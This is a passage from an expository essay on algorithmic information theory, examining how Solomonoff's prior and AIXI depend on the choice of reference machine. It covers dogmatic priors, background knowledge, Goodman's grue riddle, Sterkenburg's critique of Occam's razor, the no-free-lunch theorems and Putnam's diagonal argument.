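A stricter limit on the number of extra bits would weaken the dogma but not remove it. Suppose the machine reads $b$ bits before each program instead of seven, and leaves out the punishment only if all $b$ are zeros. The ordinary mixture has a share of $2^{-b}$, so departing is worth at most $2^{-b}$ of the maximum reward.

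| Extra bits $b$ | Share of the ordinary mixture | AIXI keeps to the policy if it expects to earn more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | half the maximum reward |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.8% of the maximum |
| 30 | about $10^{-9}$ | a billionth of the maximum |
| 425 | about $10^{-128}$ | practically nothing |

Even with one extra bit, AIXI will settle forever for 60% of the maximum reward when the ordinary mixture predicts 100% for another action. A one-bit limit would also exclude most machines people consider natural. If the universal program of combinatory logic takes 425 bits even after compression, a LISP interpreter written in combinatory logic will probably take hundreds of bits too. A limit loose enough to allow both languages would then allow nearly every dogmatic machine in the table.

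Leike and Hutter object more generally that the condition only moves the choice to the reference machine. The two requirements together are symmetric, so if a dogmatic machine is close to an ordinary one, the ordinary machine is equally close to the dogmatic one. If someone took the dogmatic machine as the reference, it would meet the condition with no extra bits.

### Putting knowledge before the data

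Another remedy is to keep the machine and give the predictor more information. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that people's predictions depend on a lifetime of observations, which Solomonoff's theory doesn't explicitly include. They describe two ways to add background knowledge $y$ when predicting a sequence $x$. One is to put $y$ in front of $x$ and predict how the combined sequence continues. The other is to supply $y$ as an extra input when measuring complexity, so that the weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ depends on $K(\nu\mid y)$. They suggest the first method for past observations and the second for a partial theory that one already trusts.

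In the extreme case, $y$ would contain all scientific knowledge, and the choice of machine would then, they conclude, hardly affect predictions.

Adding background knowledge $y$ before $x$ works if the hypotheses that the machine weights heavily predict $y$ badly, because they then lose their weight before $x$ begins. However, a hypothesis can make the same predictions as the ordinary prior $M$ until $y$ ends. Suppose that $y$ has a trillion symbols, and that a machine gives half its weight to $M$ and half to the hypothesis "as $M$ predicts for a trillion symbols, then only zeros". This hypothesis is short because it contains the number one trillion but nothing from $y$. It gives $y$ the same probability as $M$ does, so the two still have equal weight when $x$ begins, and the predictor gives a probability of at least one half to the first symbol of $x$ being zero.

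The harm to a predictor is small. The first 1 refutes the hypothesis, and over any sequence the predictor loses at most one bit more than $M$.

### Knowledge as part of the machine

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland combine the choice of machine with the choice of background knowledge (*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026). Their universal machine $U$ has an extra tape $q$ that holds all the information available to the predictor, for example a snapshot of the World Wide Web. They call $U$ and $q$ together an *information vantage point*. The amount of information needed to specify something depends on this vantage point. Someone with no copy of *Hamlet* needs the full text, but someone who knows where to find a copy needs only the title.

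Background knowledge and the choice of machine are largely interchangeable. If $q$ is finite, a designer can build it into a new machine $V$ that does without the tape exactly what $U$ does with it. If another language suits the data better, its interpreter can go on the tape, and a program only needs to give its address. Ebtekar and colleagues' code for whole numbers encodes an address of one million in 39 bits and one of one trillion in 79. Using a 100,000-bit interpreter might therefore lengthen a program by only the tens of bits that Levin hoped for.

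But the length of an address depends on how the tape is arranged. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with Jorge Luis Borges's fictional Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. The library is useless as a source of knowledge unless some books are in prominent places, because otherwise the directions to a particular book are as complex as its text.

Their main theorem concerns prediction. Let $M^q$ be the Solomonoff prior of $U$ with tape $q$, and let $\mu_p$ be any predictor with code $p$. Then on any data $x$,

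$$L_{M^q}(x)-L_{\mu_p}(x)\le MI^q(p:x)+c.$$

Here $MI^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits by which access to $p$ would reduce the loss of $M^q$ on $x$, and $c$ depends only on $U$. A predictor can do much better than $M^q$ only if its code contains information about the data that $q$ lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program, even one that uses random bits, cannot be expected to create much such information. They conclude that no predictor we could realistically find does substantially better than $M^q$.

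The theorem applies to knowledge on the tape. Rathmanner and Hutter called the two ways of adding knowledge nearly equivalent in theory, but Ebtekar and colleagues give a case where they differ. Suppose the background knowledge is a long run of zeros. If it comes before $x$ as earlier data, the probability that $x$ starts with a 1 tends to zero as the run gets longer. If it is on the tape, this probability stays above a fixed positive number no matter how long the run is, because the predictor must also compete with predictors that are judged only on $x$.

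People know different things, so each would have their own $q$. Ebtekar and colleagues propose that they could still agree on $U$ as a *Schelling point*, a choice that people converge on because each expects the others to make it. They don't specify a machine, but they suggest that it be accessible from physics and give short codes to the machines used in their proofs. As long as it does, they say, the exact choice matters little. If several machines are common knowledge, the tape can begin with interpreters for all of them, and using any one of them takes a short pointer.

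Bauwens and colleagues briefly consider using a large language model as the common standard, though they call the idea science fiction. The model's probabilities would replace $2^{-C(x)}$, and its training data would be the shared background knowledge. People would still have to agree on a model and its training data.

### What an agent with a dogmatic prior would learn

The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues compares losses on the same data, so it does not cover agents, whose actions affect the data they receive. We can still work out how background knowledge would affect an agent with a dogmatic prior, but the argument below is an inference from Leike and Hutter's construction, not a result they state.

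If the agent reads all of science while following its policy, the odds in favour of hell stay at 100 to 1 (for $\varepsilon=0.01$), whatever the text contains. Even reports of people who behaved differently and came to no harm don't change the odds, because the feared environment $\nu$ punishes only this agent's departures from the policy and gives the reports the same probability as the ordinary mixture $\xi$ does. The predictor that expected only zeros needed one more symbol to correct its mistake, but this agent would have to depart from its policy to get the evidence it needs.

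Records of the agent's own departures would help if they were part of its history, but a designer who knows the record's length can delay the punishment until after the record ends, as with the training phase discussed earlier.

Putting the knowledge on a tape doesn't help either. Every program on the dogmatic machine comes after a seven-bit prefix, including one that looks up a better machine on the tape and runs it. For 127 of the 128 possible prefixes, the better machine runs with the punishment attached.

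Agreeing on an ordinary $U$ would protect the agent better. Suppose someone's tape starts with an interpreter for a dogmatic machine, and $U$ needs ten bits to run whatever is at the start of the tape. By this route, the dogmatic programs get only about a thousandth of the prior weight, whatever else is on the tape. If the other programs contain no such threats, the agent is deterred from departing from the dogmatic policy only when doing so would raise its expected reward by less than about 0.1 per cent.

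This protection depends on $U$ being an ordinary machine, which the prediction theorem does not ensure. If everyone agreed on the dogmatic version with the seven-bit prefix instead, the constant $c$ in the theorem would rise by at most seven bits.

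## Is simplicity relative to a language, as Goodman's riddle suggests?

Agreeing on a reference machine helps only if the machine is ordinary, and people tend to call a language ordinary when its basic words are familiar, such as the names of colours. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman used a puzzle about emeralds, which he called the new riddle of induction, to argue that only familiarity sets such words apart.

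### Green and grue

Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green. Given a future date $t$, we can call an object *grue* if it is green and examined before $t$, or blue and not examined before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. If past observations support "all emeralds are green", they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations have different implications for an emerald first examined after $t$, which would be green under the first and blue under the second.

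Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a companion word, *bleen*, which applies to an object if someone examines it before $t$ and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so in their language the definition of "green" mentions a date. The form of the definitions can't show which pair of words is basic, because each pair can be defined from the other in the same way.

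### The riddle in bits

Neth rejects the idea that Solomonoff's theory solves the riddle by giving "all emeralds are green" a shorter program, because program length depends on which operations the language treats as primitive. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, and his program for ten zeros followed by ones takes six. But on universal machines he calls "gruesome", as opposed to "natural", the sequence that switches is the simpler of the two.

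A program that switches needs extra bits for the instruction to switch and for the date. In Neth's program, moving the switch from the tenth place to the millionth only means replacing a one-digit number with a six-digit one. If the date is one of $2^{20}$ days (a little over a million, or about 2,870 years), specifying it takes 20 bits, leaving aside the instruction for now.

Suppose that someone examines one new emerald every day and records its colour. We can easily build a gruesome machine from an ordinary one by swapping green and blue in its output from a fixed date $t^*$ onwards. Programs have no access to the swap, so a program that prints "green" every day must cancel it, which requires naming $t^*$. The table gives the number of bits each machine needs for dates.

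| What the emeralds do | Ordinary machine | Gruesome machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always green | 0 | 20 |
| Green until $t^*$, then blue | 20 | 0 |
| Green until some other date, then blue | 20 | 40 |
| Green, except for a blue period between $t^*$ and some other date | 40 | 20 |

The last row looks complicated, but to someone who speaks of grue and bleen it describes a single change from one to the other. The columns contain the same figures in a different order, which shows Goodman's symmetry numerically. The swap is one of Müller's renamings, all of which turn one universal machine into another.

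As with the machine whose prior favoured a thousand ones and then zeros, evidence from before the switch does not change the odds between "always green" and "green until $t^*$, then blue". Just before $t^*$, the odds are still about a million to one in favour of "always green" on the ordinary machine and a million to one against it on the gruesome machine.

Even on the ordinary machine, the 20 bits that specify the day only make a switch on any particular day improbable. There are $2^{20}$ possible days. If the instruction to switch takes $s$ bits, each of these hypotheses has $2^{-20-s}$ times the weight of "always green", and together they have $2^{-s}$ times its weight. With $s=0$, a change to blue at some time in the next 2,870 years would be as probable as "always green". With $s=10$, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of "always green".

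Goodman's problem can also arise without any change to the machine. Neth notes that predictions depend on how one encodes the world as a binary sequence, a second form of language dependence that he sets aside. Suppose two people both use the ordinary machine, but one writes 1 for a green emerald and the other writes 1 for a grue one. Before $t^*$ they write identical strings of ones, and the machine assigns a high probability to more ones. The first person concludes that the emerald examined on $t^*$ will be green, and the second that it will be blue. People who agreed on the binary lambda calculus as their standard language would therefore still have to agree on what the bits stand for.

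### Accepting the relativity

Vallinder's master's thesis in philosophy at Lund University, *Solomonoff Induction: A Solution to the Problem of the Priors?* (2012), examines whether Bayesians can use Solomonoff's prior as their starting point. In an extract in the online collection Quotables (2018), he distinguishes three responses to language dependence: accepting that no language is better than any other, arguing that some are better, or denying the dependence. He rejects the first because the theory would then seem pointless, with no reason to introduce universal machines and incomputable functions.

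Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a reference machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but in his later writings he accepted the choice as an inevitable, subjective way to put prior information into the theory (Sterkenburg 2016, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*).

Rudolf Carnap, whose work on inductive logic had inspired Solomonoff, made a similar change. In 1950 he proposed a measure of how strongly evidence supports a prediction, based on logic alone, though he did not claim that it was the only adequate one. By 1952 he had replaced it with a whole range of methods, one for each value of a parameter $\lambda$. If $s_1$ of the $s$ objects examined so far have a certain property, the probability that the next one has it is

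$$\frac{s_1+\lambda/2}{s+\lambda}$$

when the only alternatives are having the property and lacking it. After ten green emeralds out of ten, this is 0.92 for $\lambda=2$ and 0.55 for $\lambda=100$. The same ten emeralds are also grue, so the formula gives 0.92 for grue as well. For an emerald first examined after $t$, green and grue exclude each other, and the two figures add up to more than one. Before using the formula, one has to decide which words to apply it to.

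The comparison with Carnap also answers Vallinder's question. Carnap's formula uses only the number of green emeralds, not their order, so if green and blue alternate, its probability for green stays close to one half forever. Every Solomonoff prior learns the alternation, and it also learns the switch at $t^*$ once it has happened. The universal machine provides a list of hypotheses that includes every computable pattern, so even someone who thinks all machines are equally good has a reason to want that list.

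### Denying the dependence

The best argument that the dependence is only apparent starts from an older problem with the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give equal probabilities to all possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If we are indifferent about the length of the side, the probability that a cube's side is shorter than half a metre is 1/2. But these are the cubes with a volume below an eighth of a cubic metre, and if we are indifferent about volume, the probability is 1/8.

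Weights of the form $2^{-K}$ largely avoid this problem. Let $f$ be a computable one-to-one relabelling of the hypotheses, such as one that replaces each length with the corresponding volume. Like Müller's renamings of strings, this *reparametrisation* changes complexities by at most about $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program for $f$. It therefore changes the weights by at most a constant factor, which depends on $f$ but not on the hypothesis. *Regrouping* merges several hypotheses into one, as when we count many shades as a single colour. The merged hypothesis has the same weight as the original hypotheses combined, again up to a constant factor.

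Cubing a number takes a short program, so the factor for the cubes is modest. Translating green and blue into grue and bleen is also a relabelling, but its program has to contain $t^*$. So $K(f)$ is at least about 20 bits for a typical date, and the theorem allows weights to change by a factor of a million or more, as they do in the table. The prior is still invariant up to a constant factor, but that constant is large enough to cover the difference between green and grue.

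Vallinder rejects the claim that simplicity is independent of language, because the universal prior depends on the choice of reference machine. He finds the invariance theorem somewhat reassuring but still wants a way to tell good machines from bad ones.

Counting errors instead of bits might seem to avoid language. One of Vallinder's two main considerations in favour of Solomonoff's prior is that it minimises the number of errors and retractions in the worst case. A *retraction* occurs when a learner gives up a hypothesis it had accepted. Suppose we know that emeralds are either always green or change to blue once, on an unknown date. A learner who begins with "always green" retracts at most once, on seeing a blue emerald. A learner who begins with "green until $t^*$, then blue" may have to retract twice, once when the emerald on $t^*$ is green and again if the change comes later.

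This favours green without measuring any program, but it assumes at most one change between green and blue. If we instead assume at most one change between grue and bleen, the learner who begins with "always green" may have to retract twice, on $t^*$ and on some later date, while the other learner retracts at most once. So the preference for green is still relative, but to the possibilities we allow rather than to the language in which we measure program length.

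### Arguing that some languages are better

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", because people have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any. He held that when two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, we should project the one with the better entrenched words. A new word can inherit entrenchment from related words.

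Program length can represent entrenchment. An efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a word that makes up a fraction $p$ of past uses. If people have made a million predictions with "green" for every one with "grue", the code for "grue" is about 20 bits longer, which happens to be the number of bits needed to specify the date in its definition. A machine built this way would be natural in the sense that its code lengths reflect how people have reasoned. If they had always spoken of grue and bleen, the same method would have produced the gruesome machine. This did not trouble Goodman, who wanted to describe which inductive inferences we accept as valid, not to prove that they will succeed.

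Vallinder thinks a defender of Solomonoff's prior should take this general route. He suggests identifying bit strings with propositions or sensory observations, then choosing a universal machine on which the terms of the agent's own language have low complexity. He takes the reason from the philosopher Jon Williamson, who argued in 2010 that an agent's language gives her some information about the world. If people keep the words that serve them well, their vocabulary reflects which distinctions have been useful.

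That is a good reason to avoid a language whose basic words have already misled people. But it doesn't help against grue, because a vocabulary can only reflect differences its speakers have encountered, and until $t$ every prediction about examined emeralds that succeeds in terms of green also succeeds in terms of grue.

David Lewis offered a standard that does not depend on anyone's past. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he proposed that some properties are more *natural* than others, whether or not anybody has a word for them. The perfectly natural ones, perhaps mass and charge, account for the real similarities between things. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

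Lewis argued that any objective notion of simplicity needs such a distinction. He held that the laws of nature belong to the system of truths that best combines simplicity with strength. For any system, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate $F$ that applies to exactly the things in worlds where the system holds. "Everything is $F$" is then a single short axiom as strong as the whole system. If we may choose the vocabulary freely, every system can be made perfectly simple, so simplicity cannot help select the laws. Lewis therefore required that the basic words stand for natural properties. $F$ makes any system short to state, just as the designer of a reference machine can give any string a one-bit code.

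By this standard, green is not basic either, because its definition in terms of physics would be long. But grue is less natural, because its definition needs the definitions of both green and blue, plus a date. This would make the ordinary machine objectively better than the gruesome one.

It is hard to find out which properties are natural. Physicists have a list, but they reached it by preferring simple theories, and they measured simplicity in their own vocabulary. Physicists who used grue-like terms from the start could have the same observations and a different list. Lewis can explain what makes one vocabulary better than another, but people cannot use his distinction to find out whether theirs is the better one. A natural vocabulary also does not determine a whole machine. The binary lambda calculus has no words for colours, yet its terms for the two values of a bit differ in length.

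### Does the prior favour simplicity at all?

These responses assume that Solomonoff's prior expresses a preference for simplicity and ask whose simplicity it is. Sterkenburg questions the assumption. Li and Vitányi present low complexity as an objective and absolute definition of simplicity, and so as an objective version of *Occam's razor*, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Sterkenburg found the following argument suggested in many writings on the subject:

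1. Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity.
2. These predictors are reliable, because they converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data.
3. Therefore, a preference for simplicity leads to reliable predictions.

Sterkenburg's objection uses the representation theorem. Because the Solomonoff priors are the universal mixtures, we can describe the predictors in step 1 without mentioning program length, as Bayesian predictors that give positive weight to exactly the lower semicomputable hypotheses. Step 2 then follows because any Bayesian mixture converges to the truth when the truth is one of its components. The conclusion is then only that predictors that assume a computable source are reliable if the source is computable.

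He draws on Goodman to explain what such an assumption is. Any past data contain many patterns, so induction is possible only relative to the patterns we consider fit to project into the future. For a Bayesian, these are the hypotheses with positive prior weight. A Solomonoff prior treats every computable pattern as projectible, including the grue pattern for every date. The gruesome machine's predictor is just as reliable in the long run as the ordinary one, so the ordinary predictor's reliability cannot come from the extra weight its machine gives to green.

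Sterkenburg showed in 2017 that biased sources of random bits lead to the same set of priors as a fair coin, which removes another apparent link between these priors and simplicity. If ones come up 90% of the time, a program of ten ones has a probability of about 0.35 and a program of three zeros has a probability of 0.001, so the longer program has far more weight. Sterkenburg concludes that the preference for short programs may come from one way of writing the definition. The same applies to the principle of indifference, which Solomonoff had invoked because a fair coin makes all inputs of the same length equally probable.

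Even with a fair coin, a string can have high probability without having a short program. A string can have probability $2^{-10}$ because one ten-bit program prints it, or because 1,024 programs of 20 bits each do. Sterkenburg proved that for any universal machine, some non-universal machine yields exactly the same prior. There is no fixed limit on how much longer a string's shortest program can be on his machine than on a universal one.

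In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg traces the reliability to dominance, which does not depend on how one represents the prior. He also points out that every predictor corresponds to a code in which more probable strings have shorter descriptions. Even a predictor that assigns probability 1 to emeralds turning blue on $t^*$ therefore favours what is simple according to some code. Sterkenburg argues that without an independent account of which codes are legitimate, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses is meaningless.

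Sterkenburg applies this to research on neural networks. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a network's parameters are set at random, the probability of getting a given function falls roughly as $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is the function's complexity by a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a common method for shortening data with repetitions. They use this measure as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and see a similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but he thinks it identifies one particular bias, which matches one family of compression methods. In his view, calling that bias an approximation to a universal preference for simplicity explains nothing further.

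### What a defender of Occam's razor can say

Prediction depends on how soon a predictor learns as well as on its long-run reliability, and the prior weights affect how soon it learns. If "always green" is true and has a 50-bit code on the ordinary machine, the bound on a predictor's total loss is 50 bits there and about 70 bits on the gruesome one. This is consistent with Sterkenburg's argument about convergence. But the shorter code helps only if emeralds stay green. If they turn blue on $t^*$, the gruesome machine has the advantage. To claim that simple hypotheses generally deserve more prior weight, we would need to know that the world tends to be simple in the language of the ordinary machine, and no theorem about complexity shows that.

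Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must resemble Occam's razor. The weights add up to at most one, so at most $2^k$ hypotheses can have a weight of $2^{-k}$ or more. Any hypothesis with a longer description than all of these must have a smaller weight. This argument holds for every language and every prior, so it cannot decide between green and grue. Both have short descriptions in any reasonable language, and the argument applies only as descriptions get longer without limit.

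A bolder defence treats simplicity as a fact about the world. The forum post *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* tries to justify Occam's razor from the assumption that the world is computed. In the strongest version of this idea, a universal machine fed with random bits generates our observations. Worlds with short programs on that machine are then more common, and a predictor that uses the same machine has the correct prior. Sterkenburg (2016) questions the assumption, because he sees little reason to infer a limit on nature from a limit on what we can calculate. Even if we grant it, we still need to know which machine generates the world. If it is the gruesome one, then in most worlds where emeralds are green until $t^*$, they turn blue afterwards.

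## Do the no-free-lunch theorems make some such bias unavoidable?

The predictors on the ordinary machine and the gruesome machine both start with an *inductive bias*, a preference for some continuations of the data over others that fit equally well. A learner could instead start without one and give every possibility the same weight. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s, describe what happens to such a learner. The first ones concern *supervised learning*, in which a learner receives some inputs with their correct labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "no cat", and has to label inputs it has not seen. The *target function* gives the correct label for every possible input.

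Wolpert proved that if we average over all target functions with equal weight, every learner makes the same proportion of mistakes on unseen inputs. With two labels, that proportion is one half, the same as random guessing.

### Three inputs, two labels seen

If three inputs, A, B and C, each have the label 0 or 1, there are eight possible target functions. We can write these as 000, 001 and so on, giving the labels of A, B and C in order. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. If both labels are 1, the target could be 110 or 111. The table compares a learner that gives C the same label as B with one that gives C the opposite label.

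| Labels of A and B | Targets that still fit | "Same as B" is right if the target is | "Opposite of B" is right if the target is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each learner is right for four of the eight targets. Any other learner would also be right for four, because it makes one guess per row and each row has one target for each guess. Ebtekar and colleagues give the general count, which works the same way. With $n$ inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ labels seen, $k^{n-m}$ targets still fit the data, and exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them assign any particular label to a given unseen input.

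The same is true of prediction over time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are 128 rules for guessing from the previous days. Across the eight possible histories, each rule makes no wrong guesses in one, one in three, two in another three, and three in the last.

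Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorem to *cross-validation*, the standard practice of holding back some labelled data and choosing the learning method that does best on them. Choosing the method that does worst on them, which he calls anti-cross-validation, beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it, over all targets. He adds that it is hard to imagine a scientist preferring anti-cross-validation.

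### What the uniform average assumes

Giving all targets equal weight amounts to using the fair-coin prior, whose predictions never change with the data. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter object that under this prior, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies.

The average also consists almost entirely of targets that nobody could learn. With $n$ inputs and two labels, a target function is a string of $n$ bits, and on any reference machine more than 99.9% of the targets have no program shorter than $n-10$ bits, so their labels contain almost no pattern to learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore read the uniform average as an assumption that learning is impossible, which makes it unsurprising that all learners come out equally good.

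Wolpert answers that he uses the uniform average to compare methods and never meant to recommend it. He also has a version of the theorem that averages over priors instead of targets. If one method does better than another under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the others. So pointing out that the real world is not uniform doesn't show which method is better, because a non-uniform world could favour either.

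Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this moves the same average up one level, where Wolpert would still have to justify it. They keep the weaker claim that every learner that uses only the data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. For example, if the target is 110, "same as B" fails and "opposite of B" succeeds. This claim needs no average, and it is enough to show that every such learner has a bias.

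Ebtekar and colleagues apply the theorem to a series of learning problems and find that a learner cannot get its bias from experience alone. Past problems, even completely solved ones, give no information about the next one unless the learner already has a bias about how problems resemble each other. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution in which each creature has a fixed response, one of 19, to each of 19 possible inputs. Every day brings a new input, and only the creatures with the correct response survive. After three days, all the survivors have three correct responses. But if the first generation contained every combination of responses equally often, only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day, the same share as on the first.

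### A free lunch from the universal prior

Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform prior with the Solomonoff prior, rescaled into an ordinary probability measure. The inputs are all strings of $n$ bits, and the learner sees the labels of all but $k$ of them. They prove that, for large enough $n$, some learner has expected error below one half.

Their learner predicts 1 everywhere if all the labels it has seen are ones. Otherwise it picks one label and predicts it for every unseen input. For any set of targets, one of the two labels is wrong at most half the time on average, so in this case the learner does no worse than chance. The advantage comes from a single target, the one that labels everything 1. It has a short program, so its prior probability stays above some fixed $\delta$ however large $n$ is, and the learner makes no mistakes on it. There are $2^k-1$ other targets with ones on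 all the training inputs, and their probabilities tend to zero as $n$ grows. The expected error is therefore at most about

$$\tfrac12(1-\delta).$$

If $\delta=2^{-10}$, as the ten-bit code for "ones for ever" on the first toy machine suggests, this is 0.4995. Lattimore and Hutter call their proposition "extremely weak".

The proposition holds on every reference machine, but $\delta$ and the size from which it holds both depend on the machine. On the second toy machine, where "ones for ever" has a code of a thousand bits, that code guarantees only $\delta=2^{-1000}$. For any fixed number of inputs $N$, there are also universal machines on which the no-free-lunch theorem applies exactly. We can build one by adapting the construction behind the indifference prior. The new machine reads $N$ random bits and uses them to decide which of the first $N$ bits of the original machine's output to flip,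 so every string of $N$ labels is equally probable. It is still universal, because it behaves like the original machine when the $N$ random bits are all zeros.

The choice of machine can also determine which learner has the advantage. Suppose one machine gives the targets 000 and 111 a probability of 1/4 each and the other six targets 1/12 each. "Same as B" is then right with probability 2/3. If a second machine instead gives 001 and 110 the probability of 1/4 each, "opposite of B" is right with probability 2/3. Both machines are possible because universal priors can have any distribution over strings of a given length, as Ebtekar and colleagues note.

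Lattimore and Hutter also give a better learner. It looks at the list of all inputs, including those without labels, and picks the simplest labelling of the whole list that agrees with the labels it has seen. If the training inputs are a random fraction $\theta$ of $n$ inputs, and the target takes $\kappa$ bits to describe given the list, the proportion of errors on the rest is at most roughly

$$\frac{2\kappa}{\theta n}$$

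when $\theta$ is small, $n$ is large and the list of inputs is simple.

The random choice of training inputs is important. In their example, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits in numerical order, and the correct label is the first bit. A learner trained on the first eight sees only zeros, so the simplest labelling that fits is probably all zeros, which is wrong for every remaining input. A sequence predictor would discover the error at the ninth input and could adapt, but a classifier gets no feedback after training, so a mistaken preference can affect every input it has not seen.

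The rough bound leaves out constants that Lattimore and Hutter estimate at around 100 to 500 on a natural machine. If each is 500, and the learner sees a tenth of the labels for a list of a million inputs, the full bound on the error rate for a 50-bit target is about 0.8%. On a machine that needs 300 more bits to describe the target, it rises to about 1.3%. With 100,000 more bits, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. It is also useless for a list of a thousand inputs, even without any extra bits. Lattimore and Hutter accept that the choice of machine can have a fairly large effect on small problems.

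Wolpert says that attempts to refute his theorems with algorithmic information theory simply assume a particular prior. Lattimore and Hutter agree that simplicity is a bias, but consider it a universal one because it favours no type of structured problem over any other. This is true only up to the constants, which entirely determine the result in the example with three inputs.

### Justification relative to a model

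Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask how the no-free-lunch theorems can be true when learning theory has many proofs that some methods are better than others. They answer that the theorems apply to *data-only* learners, rules that turn data into predictions with no other input. Many standard methods are *model-dependent*, meaning the user must supply a set of hypotheses or a prior as well as the data.

Their main example is *empirical risk minimisation*. The user supplies a set $\mathcal F$ of possible classification rules, and the method chooses the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data. If $\mathcal F$ is finite and the $n$ training examples are independent draws from the same source, the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in $\mathcal F$ by at most

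$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a user supplies a set of a million rules and 10,000 independent examples from one source. Choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples gives an error rate that is, on average, at most 0.026 above that of the best rule in the set, whatever the source. Choosing the rule with the most mistakes leads just as reliably towards the worst rule. This is a good reason to prefer the first method, whichever set the user supplies. The no-free-lunch theorems still apply to the combination of method and set, because a set without any good rule leads to bad predictions.

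Wolpert does not accept guarantees of this kind as reasons to choose a method. They fix the target and average over the data one might have received, but a user knows the data and not the target. He argues that applying such a guarantee to the user's situation always takes an assumption about which targets are probable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no need to assign probabilities to targets, because it is unclear what those probabilities would mean and the guarantee holds for each source separately.

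Sterkenburg and Grünwald also treat Bayesian learning as model-dependent, because it gives no predictions until someone supplies a prior. We can read Solomonoff's theory in the same way, as a method that takes data and a reference machine. In their terms, a *subjective* user chooses a machine whose weights express real beliefs, and the resulting predictions are the best possible by the user's own standards. A *pragmatic* user only assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses and chooses the weights for convenience. The loss bound supports the pragmatic attitude for a predictor, but not for an agent, because poor weights can deprive an agent of reward forever.

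Neither attitude justifies the machine itself. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues the same about inductive models in general, since a method can work well relative to any suitable model, but no model works well in all situations. Any reason to trust a model rests on earlier inferences, which have assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that this is the old problem of induction, which the theorems about learning algorithms neither solve nor make worse.

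### Putnam's diagonal argument

Wolpert averages mostly over random targets, so his result leaves open whether some learner could succeed whenever there is something to learn. In a 1963 criticism of Carnap's inductive logic, Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method can do both. This obstacle is a reason for using semimeasures.

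Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Let $p$ be any computable predictor, and write $p(1\mid x)$ for the probability it gives to a 1 after the string $x$. Build a sequence one bit at a time by the rule

$$x_{t+1}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(1\mid x_{1:t})\le\tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A program can compute this sequence by running $p$ at each step and choosing a bit to which $p$ gives probability at most one half. The predictor $p$ therefore has a log loss of at least one bit per step and never converges to the right predictions. If the program can only approximate the probabilities, it can still find a bit with probability below 0.51, which is enough to prevent convergence. Another program that computes the sequence predicts it perfectly.

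We can do this for Carnap's formula with $\lambda=2$, which gives a 1 the probability $(s_1+1)/(s+2)$ after $s_1$ ones among $s$ bits. The first probability is 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The next is 2/3, so the second bit is 0. The next two are 1/2 and 3/5, so the next two bits are 1 and 0. The sequence that defeats this formula is 101010…, a very simple pattern.

Adding the missing pattern doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we average Carnap's formula with the hypothesis "101010…", giving each a weight of one half. The new predictor gives a 1 the probability 3/4 at the first step, so the rule chooses 0. This refutes the added hypothesis, and Carnap's formula alone determines the later predictions. The resulting sequence is 01101010…, which alternates from its third bit. If we added that pattern too, the rule would produce another. Even a mixture over infinitely many patterns fails if it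 is computable.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald count Putnam's result as an instance of their weaker no-free-lunch statement. The main objection to Wolpert's theorem does not apply to Putnam's result, because the sequence on which the predictor fails has a pattern that another program finds.

### What universal priors give up

Solomonoff's theory keeps Putnam's first requirement and drops the second. If predictions need not be computable, the simplest solution is a mixture of all computable probability measures, which learns every computable pattern and is itself an ordinary probability measure. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts uncomputable predictions should not settle for this mixture.

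The usual universal priors are closer to being computable, since a program can approximate them from below. This blocks Putnam's construction, which requires knowing that a probability is at most one half. A program can't confirm that from an estimate that may still rise.

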